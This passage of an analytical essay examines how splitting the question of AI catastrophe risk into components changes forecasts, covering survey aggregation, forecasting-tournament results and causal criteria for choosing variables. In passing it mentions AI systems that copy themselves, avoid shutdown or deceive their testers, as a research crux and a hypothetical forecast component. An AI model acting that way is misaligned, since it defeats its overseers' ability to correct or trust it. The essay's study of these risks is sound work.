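Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. A LessWrong writer calculated the correlation for each of the 15 pairs of premises, and 13 were positive. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

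The writer advised readers to put almost no trust in the 0.4% figure. The correlations are not independent, since each premise appears in five of the pairs. The figure is also the chance of seeing such data if there were no pattern, which is different from the chance that there is no pattern. The writer also wondered whether they would have included a result that went against their view. Finally, Soares had given only three numbers, which the writer spread evenly over the six premises. This made his estimates high on every premise and pushed the correlations up.

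A correlation between reviewers' answers can't show that any one of them adjusted too little when assuming the earlier premises were true, though the writer used it to illustrate that claim. Suppose one reviewer is sure that institutions are careless and gives each of six steps 90%, while another is sure they are careful and gives each step 30%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet neither has a reason to raise the later probabilities after assuming the earlier steps, because both were already certain about the institutions. If instead every reviewer is unsure about the institutions and gives each step 60%, they have all adjusted too little, but there is no correlation because their answers are identical.

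The correlation does matter to a reader who can't decide which reviewer to believe. The two reviewers in the example have totals of 53% and 0.07%, and such a reader should average those totals, which gives 27%. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 4.7%.

### One survey and several totals

The choice between those two kinds of average is central to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The essay reports a survey of 42 readers of online forums about AI and related subjects, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed AGI had been invented, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which somebody deliberately ordered the AI to do something catastrophic.

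| Estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer to a direct question | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Product of the average answers to six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The same people answered both the direct question and the six steps, so comparing their answers gives a rare estimate of the effect of splitting the question. The product of the average answers to the six steps is lower than the direct answer by about a fifth for all respondents and a quarter for the experts. This gap may overstate the effect, because direct answers can include routes outside the six steps. Also, if respondents who give high estimates for one step give high estimates for others, multiplying the averages gives a lower figure than averaging each person's own product.

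The essay's headline figure is much lower, at 1.6%. The essay uses 5,000 simulations, each of which takes one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers together. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why people have seen no signs of alien civilisations. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. A low answer at any step lowers the product, and later answers can't raise it again because none can be greater than one.

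The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across the simulations. Calculating it involves converting each simulation's probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), taking the nth root of the product of all n odds, and converting the result back into a probability. Very low results lower this figure far more than they lower an ordinary average. If half the simulations gave 30% and the other half 0.1%, the ordinary average would be 15% and the geometric mean of the odds would be about 2%.

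Someone who thinks the two halves are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 15%, by the law of total probability. The geometric mean is useful for combining different people's forecasts of one event, because an ordinary average barely changes when one forecast drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. But most of the simulated forecasts combine answers from several people, so no respondent gave them. The ordinary average of many such simulations would be close to 18.7%, because the average of a product of independent draws equals the product of their averages. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of summary statistic.

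The simulations also assume that answers to different steps are independent, and the essay's author concedes that the method fails if they are correlated. This assumption has a limited effect on the headline result. In the example of the two reviewers, mixing their answers at random lowers the ordinary average of the totals from 27% to 4.7%, but it leaves the geometric mean at 2% and changes the geometric mean of the odds only slightly. Keeping each respondent's answers together would mainly raise the ordinary average and produce more very high and very low totals.

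In one test, the essay merges some of the six steps to leave four. Fewer of the simulations then gave a very low risk, but the geometric mean hardly changed. This tested only the arithmetic, because the author combined answers that respondents had already given. People asked only four questions might have answered differently.

### Questions that two opposed groups shared

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), a Forecasting Research Institute study, examined why well-informed people disagree so much. It brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), and eleven were experts concerned about AI. They read, argued and forecast over eight weeks. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned expert for 31.

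At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of the participants who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's reasoning well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

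The participants also looked for shared sub-questions, called cruxes, whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

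A crux can matter to both groups and still leave most of the gap between them, as an invented example shows. A concerned forecaster gives a 50% chance that the answer to the crux is yes, and would put the risk at 25% if it is yes and 15% if it is no, which averages to 20%. A sceptic gives a 10% chance that the answer is yes, and would put the risk at 1% if it is yes and 0.02% if it is no, which averages to about 0.12%. The gap between them is about 20 points. It would shrink to 15 points if the answer turned out to be no, and widen to 24 if it turned out to be yes, even though the sceptic's estimate would have risen eightfold.

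The 5% applies to only one question. Several together might close more of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure how the answers were related. Still, the groups apparently disagreed mainly about what would follow from the answers. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the implied chance of catastrophe once it exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Forecasting the arrival of such AI separately therefore explains none of the difference between the groups.

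The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. So part of the gap in the original forecasts came from the deadline and from what counted as a catastrophe. The original definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One reader of the results thought this would include only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he considered existential catastrophes.

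Forecasters who answered the same question did not necessarily decompose it in the same way. According to another reader, the concerned group's summary of its own case began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' summary of that case omitted this claim. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. The study recorded both groups' probabilities on shared questions, but some of the difference may have come from the lists of conditions and the precedents each group had in mind.

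### What later surveys add

Accuracy on short-term questions has not settled whether to trust superforecasters or experts more on AI risk. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast a range of threats. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median expert put it at 12%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. More of the tournament's questions resolve by 2030, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes plans to check whether forecasters who do well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

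The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. One question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, but Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave it at least 81% and another quarter 30% or less. The experts disagreed this widely about a single well-defined event, without a list of components that could explain the disagreement.

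In mid-2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, first assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

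These medians limit how much of the difference between forecasts can come from disagreement about the speed of progress. If progress is either rapid or slow, a forecaster who accepts both medians and gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. One who gives it an 80% chance gets 8.4%, which is 2.3 times as high. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'.

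The panel's figure of 23% for rapid progress can't simply be put into the formula. Since a correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it can no longer be read as a plain probability, because respondents were predicting how panellists would later judge the outcome.

Another 2026 survey shows why forecasts for a list of risks are hard to compare with the answer to a single question. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 24 categories of risk. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing, by 2030, catastrophic harm, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if the same events account for all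 18, it could be little more than 10%.

The institute's panel answered a single question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. If it happened at all, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031 overall. The MIT figures may be higher because the MIT list had 24 separate entries, as partition dependence would predict. But the two panels had different members, and the MIT definition includes political harms that the institute's question leaves out.

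### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

Forecasts can differ much more when forecasters also use different lists of conditions. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at about 0.4%. They define transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable human tasks, including physical ones, at or below the cost of human labor. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

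| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
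| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The five possible derailments have precedents, since wars, pandemics and depressions all have historical rates. Slow industrial projects are precedents for the robots and chips. The first three conditions are the least familiar, and their probabilities multiply to 3.8%. The probability of avoiding all five derailments is 38%, so the forecast would still be only about 1% without them.

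This forecast is about when AI arrives, so it corresponds to Carlsmith's first premise. Replacing his 65% for that premise with 0.4% and keeping his other numbers would lower his overall estimate from 5% to about 0.03%. The two figures use different definitions and deadlines (2043 for the 0.4%, 2070 for the 65%), but the substitution shows how much splitting one component into a long list of conditions can affect the whole forecast.

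A critic of the paper called it "very unnecessarily conjunctive", because success in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. Very efficient software, for example, could run cheaply on ordinary chips. Similarly, a student might need 100 marks in total from two exams and have an even chance of getting at least 50 in each. If the results are independent, the chance of reaching 50 in both is 25%. The chance of reaching 100 in total is higher, because 60 and 40 is enough. It is about 50% if the student's mark in each exam is as likely to be a given amount above 50 as below it.

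One of the two co-authors replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier successes, so the method already allows for such connections. This answers the objection about arithmetic but not the one about trade-offs. Conditioning helps only if every condition is needed, or if the forecaster counts a condition as met when progress elsewhere has made it irrelevant. The critic later conceded that the section on computing costs covers AI that is much more efficient than the brain, but still could not tell what the earlier 60% and 40% referred to. Another reader thought the list was uneven. For instance, a war over Taiwan might speed up AI as well as delay it, but the list has a separate entry only for the delay.

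The average of the ten probabilities (again the geometric mean) is 58%. An average of 79% would have given an overall probability of 10%. This fits the pattern described by the multiple stage fallacy, but it doesn't show that any of the numbers is wrong.

Later developments make some of these estimates look too low. In 2023 the co-author who replied thought it clear that the algorithms did not yet exist. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that METR put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Progress has surprised forecasters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring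 2026 the median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

This is good evidence that the first condition's probability should be above 60%, at least for work on a computer. It is weaker evidence about the second, because the co-author worried mainly about tasks that AI must learn by acting in the real world, such as driving, where each trial is slow and expensive. Regulation has not derailed AI, though the US government did suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic released their successors in November. The conditions about robots, wars and depressions have 17 years left to run.

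Suppose a forecaster now gives the first three conditions probabilities of 95%, 80% and 50%. The product rises tenfold, to about 4%. The other seven probabilities multiply to 10.4%, so a reader who accepts them cannot forecast more than that, whatever happens in AI research, even if the first three conditions are certain.

The median expert on the panel gives AGI an 80% chance of existing by 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and 50% by 2050, which gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. But the panel's definition leaves out physical work and lets AI cost up to five times as much as a person. Removing the robots from the list of ten raises its product to 0.7%, and removing the limit on cost as well raises it to 4.2%. So the list's stricter target might account for up to a factor of ten, leaving a difference of a factor of five or more. The comparison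 is only approximate because the panel's question also depends on most panellists agreeing that AGI exists.

### Diffusion or automated research

Two influential accounts of AI's future published in 2025 differ more in the stages they separate than in their arithmetic. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, separates new AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, people's and firms' decisions to adopt those applications, and the applications' diffusion through the economy. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others, divides the future by how much AI research AI can do. AI first becomes as good as the best programmers, then as good as the best AI researchers, then much better than them, and finally far better than people at everything. Each stage speeds up progress to the next, about fivefold at the first stage and 25-fold at the second.

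| Work | Main components | Where precedents survive | Where the novelty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Ten technical and social conditions | Wars, recessions, slow industrial projects | Algorithms, learning and cost |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Methods, applications, adoption, diffusion | Applications, adoption and diffusion | Mostly the methods |
| *AI 2027* | Stages of automated AI research | Trends in computing power and AI abilities | The feedback from AI to its own development |

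The main precedent for slow diffusion is electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. They say AI may differ because companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and capable AI systems might help to deploy themselves. Novelty in the methods could therefore spread to the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as familiar. But a rapid rise in users is weak evidence of this, because people can start using a tool long before businesses reorganise around it.

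*AI 2027* also has to make assumptions about a new situation, in which AI does the research. Past growth in computing power and AI abilities came mostly from human researchers, so it cannot directly show how fast progress would then be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes survey questions designed to collect forecasts about this.

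The two works also answer different questions to some extent. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A forecast of catastrophe, however, depends on whether harm requires diffusion. If a dangerous system can cause harm from inside the company that built it, decades of slow adoption elsewhere offer little protection, and a forecaster who multiplies by the chance of wide adoption has added a step that the harm doesn't require. But if an AI system can gain power only after many institutions come to depend on it, a forecast that leaves out diffusion makes the danger look closer than it is.

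The *AI 2027* team's later work suggests that changing the numbers can move a forecast by years even when the stages stay much the same. In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published a new model, which again runs from automated coding through automated research to superintelligence. They forecast full automation of coding several years later than in their earlier model, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. They had also rebuilt much of the model, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the revised estimate.

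### When one author chooses both

Comparing two published forecasts usually can't show whether they differ because of the decomposition or the forecaster. Suppose forecaster A gets 2% with one decomposition, and forecaster B gets 40% with another. If they swapped decompositions, A might get 3% and B 30%, which would mean the disagreement is mostly between the forecasters. Or A might get 35% and B 3%, which would mean it comes mostly from the decompositions.

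Kokotajlo and Lifland gave estimates of 65% and 30% when they reviewed Carlsmith's report, years before they co-wrote *AI 2027*. Their high estimates therefore don't depend on splitting the future into stages of automated research. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities and give none in their essay. No one has published estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers for the ten conditions of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

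When the same people answered in two formats, their totals differed by a fairly small ratio. In the survey behind *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the direct answers were 1.2 to 1.3 times the products of the step probabilities, and Kokotajlo's stated total was 1.5 times his product. By comparison, Lifland's total was 74 times Garfinkel's on the same list of steps. Most of the spread among forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore seems to come from the probabilities people give, though definitions, deadlines and ways of averaging also make large differences. The effect of the format can still be large in percentage points. Kokotajlo's two totals differ by 21 points, which is about four times Carlsmith's entire estimate.

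These comparisons probably understate the effect of decomposition, because people who answer in two formats can remember their first answers and try to match them. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements into those about definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A difference in any of these premises could change both the components a person lists and the probabilities they assign to each.

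One reader of the 2023 study suggested that sceptics don't need a detailed scenario because they can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever occurred. People who expect a break with the past, in this view, have to explain how it would come about, usually in several steps. If that is right, a forecaster's conclusion may partly determine the length and direction of their list, even when the probabilities they attach to it are sincere.

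## Splitting a question where its causes are separable

The rules of probability give no reason to prefer one complete decomposition over another. The strongest candidate for such a reason comes from the study of causes, and it favors components that match separable causes, meaning causes that can change one at a time while the others work as before. For example, a car's brakes and headlights are separable, so if a mechanic fits a new type of brake, the owner has no record for the brakes but can still rely on the old record for the headlights. Similarly, if AI alters only some of the causes of a catastrophe, components that match the causes would separate what is new from what still has precedents.

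### Strong links inside each part

In 1962 the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon described systems he called nearly decomposable, in which the links within each part are much stronger than the links between parts. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach about the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out.

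Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves every hour, and the difference between two rooms shrinks by 1% every hour. After ten hours, only 0.1% of the difference between the cubicles remains, but 90% of the difference between the rooms does. Someone predicting the temperature of one room this afternoon can therefore ignore the other rooms. After 300 hours, only 5% of the difference between the rooms remains, so someone predicting that far ahead has to consider the whole building, but needs only the average temperature of each room.

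Whether forecasters can treat parts of the world separately depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. A national regulator will probably work in much the same way next year whatever AI companies do. By 2070, the date in Carlsmith's report, AI will have had time to affect the regulator's staff, its budget and the voters it ultimately answers to. A decomposition that suits a one-year forecast may therefore be a poor choice for Carlsmith's question.

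Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and society. Employees deal mostly with people in their own department, for example, and the price of most goods depends heavily on the prices of only a few others. He made an exception for consumer spending, which has strong links to most parts of the economy. Advanced AI might be a similar exception, because developers, regulators and attackers could all come to depend on the same few systems.

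*Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's account left out non-linear effects, in which a small initial difference can lead to a large one later. A single spark is a weak link between a campfire and a forest, but it can burn the forest down. A forecast that drops a link because it is weak is therefore hard to trust. Causes linked in this way can still be separable, since a fire service can improve its response without changing how dry the forest is.

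### Causes with a clear effect

The philosopher James Woodward proposed more detailed criteria in 2016. In his theory, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. An intervention is a manipulation that affects Y only through X, such as when researchers decide at random which patients get a drug.

*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists seven of Woodward's criteria for choosing variables. It should be clear what intervening on a variable would involve, changing it should have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest, and it should be possible in principle to change it independently of the others. The relations between variables should stay the same when background conditions change and be as close to deterministic as possible. A diagram of the variables should show the real causal dependencies. Once a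 researcher knows a variable's direct causes, its more distant causes should give no further information about it.

Several natural components of an AI forecast do badly on these criteria. "Humanity responds wisely" fails the first one, because it isn't clear what anyone would have to change to make it true. "AI can do the work of the best researchers" and "AI can deceive the people who test it" are clearer, but a developer may be unable to change one without changing the other.

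The standard example of an ambiguous effect is that of total cholesterol, which Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed in 2004. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong imagines a trial in which patients on a diet that keeps their total at a medium level are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high total. Even without random error, the trial would not reveal the effect of total cholesterol, because a medium total can consist of medium amounts of both or of a lot of LDL and very little HDL, and these combinations affect the heart differently.

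As an invented example, suppose a patient has a total cholesterol of 200 and a 10% risk of heart disease. Each extra 10 points of LDL adds one percentage point to the risk, and each extra 10 points of HDL subtracts one. If a diet raises the total to 240, the risk increases to 14% if the rise is all LDL and falls to 6% if it is all HDL. We therefore can't predict how a rise to 240 would change the risk without knowing how much of it comes from each.

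The category "regulation" can have the same fault. One law might require AI companies to report failures, and protect those that do, so that others can learn from the failures. Another might impose a heavy fine for every failure that comes to light, so that companies hide them. Both make regulation stricter. Suppose the first cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and the second raises it to 14%. A forecaster who estimates only the probability of strict regulation can't assign it a single effect on the risk. A historical study that mixed equal numbers of the two laws might find that regulation makes no difference, because their opposite effects would cancel out.

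In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) point out that many economic variables, such as gross domestic product and total imports, are also sums or averages of things that may have different effects. They add that a variable can be well defined alongside some variables and badly defined alongside others. Strictness of regulation might be a good component for forecasting how much AI companies spend on lawyers, because both laws increase that spending.

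A badly defined variable can also make an effect look like a cause. Suppose HDL causes one disease and LDL causes another, and the amounts of HDL and LDL in people's blood are unrelated. A researcher who records only total cholesterol and the two diseases will find the diseases unrelated too. But among people with the same high total, those without the first disease tend to have less HDL, and so more LDL and a higher chance of the second disease. Casini and colleagues show that standard software for finding causes will infer from this pattern that the diseases raise cholesterol. They propose a way to detect such variables, but it requires a lot of data, which forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have.

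The remedy is to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL, or "regulation" with the two laws. A forecaster could keep splitting variables indefinitely, since one country's reporting law also differs from another's. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* proposes stopping when a variable has the same effect however someone brings it about. Many arrangements of atoms give the same LDL level, but the example assumes they all affect the heart the same way, so a doctor can ignore the differences.

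Dong is less strict, because broad variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases. He thinks a researcher can keep a broad variable if its effects don't vary too much, or by studying only similar settings. For example, more diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. An ecologist can still treat diversity as a cause of stability among habitats where the interactions are similar. A forecaster could likewise keep "regulation" as a component by counting only laws of one type, though this would leave fewer past cases to use.

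### How much changes when the setting changes

These criteria describe good variables, but localized novelty also depends on the claim that a change as large as the arrival of advanced AI will leave many causes unchanged. The machine-learning paper *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) describes a general version of this claim. In the paper, a mechanism is the process by which a variable's direct causes determine its value. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, the mechanisms in a system don't influence or carry information about each other, so one can change while the rest stay the same. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds that when the setting changes, usually only a few mechanisms change.

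In a standard example, higher altitude makes a town colder, but the town's temperature has no effect on its altitude. The table gives invented figures for two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that are high | 50% | 20% |
| High towns that are cold | 80% | 80% |
| Low towns that are cold | 20% | 20% |
| Towns that are cold | 50% | 32% |
| Cold towns that are high | 80% | 50% |
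| Warm towns that are high | 20% | 6% |

The first three rows split the question in the direction of the cause, from altitude to temperature, and the last three split it in the opposite direction. Both decompositions are complete, so they agree on every total. But a forecaster who knows country A and wants to predict country B has to replace only one number in the first decomposition and all three in the second. The hypothesis therefore supports choosing, among coherent decompositions, the one with more numbers that still hold in a new setting.

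Localized novelty is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis applied to AI. The hypothesis describes what usually happens, so AI could be an exception even if it is true. Evidence about other changes can therefore only show how often exceptions occur.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Much of the research that uses the hypothesis assumes it is true. For example, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) compare possible causal diagrams for the same variables. They count how many mechanisms must have changed between settings under each diagram, and prefer the diagram with the fewest changes. In the towns example, this would correctly favour altitude as the cause. If every mechanism changed at once, the count would no longer distinguish between the diagrams.

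Studies of real data have been less encouraging. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues examined five data sets on subjects such as incomes in different American states. A model that predicts income from age, education and occupation can fail in a new state because the mix of people differs, or because similar people earn different amounts there. They found that changes in the relation between the characteristics and the outcome were the most common. These changes may still be sparse, since one unrecorded cause, such as the local cost of living, could account for them. But a forecaster who has left out that cause will see the conditional probabilities change without knowing why.

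*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only the likely causes of an outcome with models that used all the available information, in 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as health, employment and education. The models with all the information were more accurate in every task, both in the original setting and in a new one. A causal variable can have a stable effect on an outcome and still contain too little information to predict it well.

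This result supports Rice's point that scientists build models for many purposes besides finding causes, and that Woodward's criteria don't help with all of them. A barometer helps predict storms even though it doesn't cause them. Its reading loses its value only if someone breaks its connection with the weather, for example by sealing the barometer in a pressurised cabin. A forecaster of AI risk needs to consider how many such connections AI will break. The settings in these two studies differed much less than a world with AI that can outplan people would differ from the present one. The studies show that causal knowledge gives no automatic advantage under moderate changes, but they provide little evidence about extreme ones.

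### Carrying a precedent into a new setting

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one setting can be used in another. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people's ages are different. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can keep the effects and replace only the ages:

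P\*(y given do(x)) = Σ P(y given do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is a person's age group. The asterisk marks probabilities in the new city, and "do" means that someone sets x deliberately, as in an experiment. The researchers take the effect for each age group from the old city, weight it by that group's share of the new city's population, and add up the results for all the age groups (Σ). This is the law of total probability with one set of numbers taken from each city.

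The same method can adjust a precedent for AI. Suppose that regulators have responded to 70% of the visible failures of past technologies and 10% of the hidden ones, and that 90% of the failures were visible. Overall, they responded to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10%, or 64%. Now suppose a forecaster expects only 40% of serious AI failures to be visible. If regulators respond to each type of failure as they did before, the new response rate is

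0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%

A forecaster with a single component called "regulators respond" would probably have used the historical 64%, which is almost twice as high. One who considered the whole record irrelevant would have had to guess. Splitting the component by visibility lets the forecaster use most of the record while allowing for what is new about AI.

The precedent applies to AI only if both response rates carry over, and each rate may itself be an average over different kinds of cases. Suppose regulators responded to 85% of visible failures in products that were easy to recall, such as cars, and to 40% in products that were hard to recall. If two-thirds of the visible failures were in easily recalled products, the average is the 70% in the record. But anyone who can copy an AI system may be able to keep using it after a recall. If visible AI failures therefore resemble those in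 products that were hard to recall, the overall response rate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10%, or 22%. Like total cholesterol, "visible failure" combines components that need to be considered separately, which the forecaster could not have learned from the 70% figure alone.

### Whether the criterion rules out enough

A criterion is of little use if a forecaster can satisfy it with almost any list. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's theory has this weakness. Her main example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, which pecks at a scarlet target. Most people would say that the target's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet, because any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

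Woodward's principle of proportionality, that a cause should contain just enough detail to account for its effect, is supposed to give this result. Franklin-Hall replies that a theorist can choose a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan would stop the pigeon pecking, and each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect. The variable therefore meets the formal definition of proportionality, which gives no reason to prefer red.

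One response is to require that the variable cover every way the effect could come about. This excludes the choice between scarlet and cyan, but it favours an absurdly broad variable. If the pigeon would also peck when someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with electricity, the best explanation becomes that it saw red or one of these other things happened. By the same rule, an ecologist could not explain a fall in the number of rabbits by an increase in foxes, but would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of disease, and so on.

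A demand for stability does not remove the problem, even though it seems to favour "red" over the long list, because each item on the list needs its own background conditions, such as enough light to see the target. The theorist can write those conditions into the variable. The variable then lists every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck, and its link to pecking holds whatever else changes.

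Forecasters can build the same sort of component, such as "conditions arise that are sufficient for AI to cause a catastrophe." Its link to catastrophe is stable, since the conditional probability is 100% in any setting. But the component is useless, because estimating whether such conditions will arise means answering the original question.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends Woodward. He thinks Franklin-Hall misreads the principle of proportionality, and that Woodward's theory already contains a reason to reject the broad variables. In that theory, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Someone who learns only that the pigeon either saw red, got food or had its chin tickled doesn't know whether removing the target would have stopped it pecking. "Red" is specific enough to identify what to change,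 and general enough to cover every shade that would have worked. "Sufficient conditions arise" fails as a component because it doesn't identify which cause would have to change for the risk to fall.

Requiring that components can change independently also helps rule out a component that includes every condition sufficient for catastrophe. Franklin-Hall's argument is about explanations that cite a single cause, but a decomposition has several components. A component this broad would overlap with any other component about AI risk, so nobody could change the others while holding it fixed.

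These replies rule out the most contrived lists but leave many ordinary ones. "Institutions fail to correct the technology" and "nothing stops the system", from the two lists compared earlier, both look acceptable until the forecaster asks whether they mix causes with different effects. Franklin-Hall thinks any tighter limit would have to depend on either which properties are natural or human interests, such as a preference for causes people can already control. A list of controllable causes would suit a government choosing between policies, but some of the risk may come from causes no government controls.

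### Causes that react to each other

Changing one social cause may change others, because people adjust to what others do. In the example of the regulators, suppose a government raises the response rate for visible failures from 70% to 90%. If 40% of AI failures are still visible, regulators will respond to 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10%, or 42% of all failures, up from 34%. But companies now have more to lose from a visible failure. If they hide more failures, so that only 20% are visible, the overall rate falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The stricter policy then lowers the overall response rate because the two components are not separable.

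Dong discusses a related problem with social categories. Their boundaries are often unclear and can change over time, and classifying people can alter how they behave, which philosophers call a looping effect. People also disagree about what some categories are. When imagining a change to someone's race, one person might picture different genes, and another a different upbringing and different treatment by others. These changes would have different effects. Dong thinks more data may not settle the disagreement, because it is about what race is.

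"Alignment", the usual word for making AI systems behave as intended, raises a similar difficulty. Two forecasters can both give "AI is aligned" a 70% chance when one means that the system obeys its owner and the other means that it also refuses to help its owner hurt people. Making a disobedient system obedient reduces the risk that it will act against its owner, but may increase the risk that a malicious owner will use it successfully. The forecasters can resolve the ambiguity by splitting the component into obedience and refusal to help with harm, as a doctor splits total cholesterol, provided that they can agree on what those two mean.

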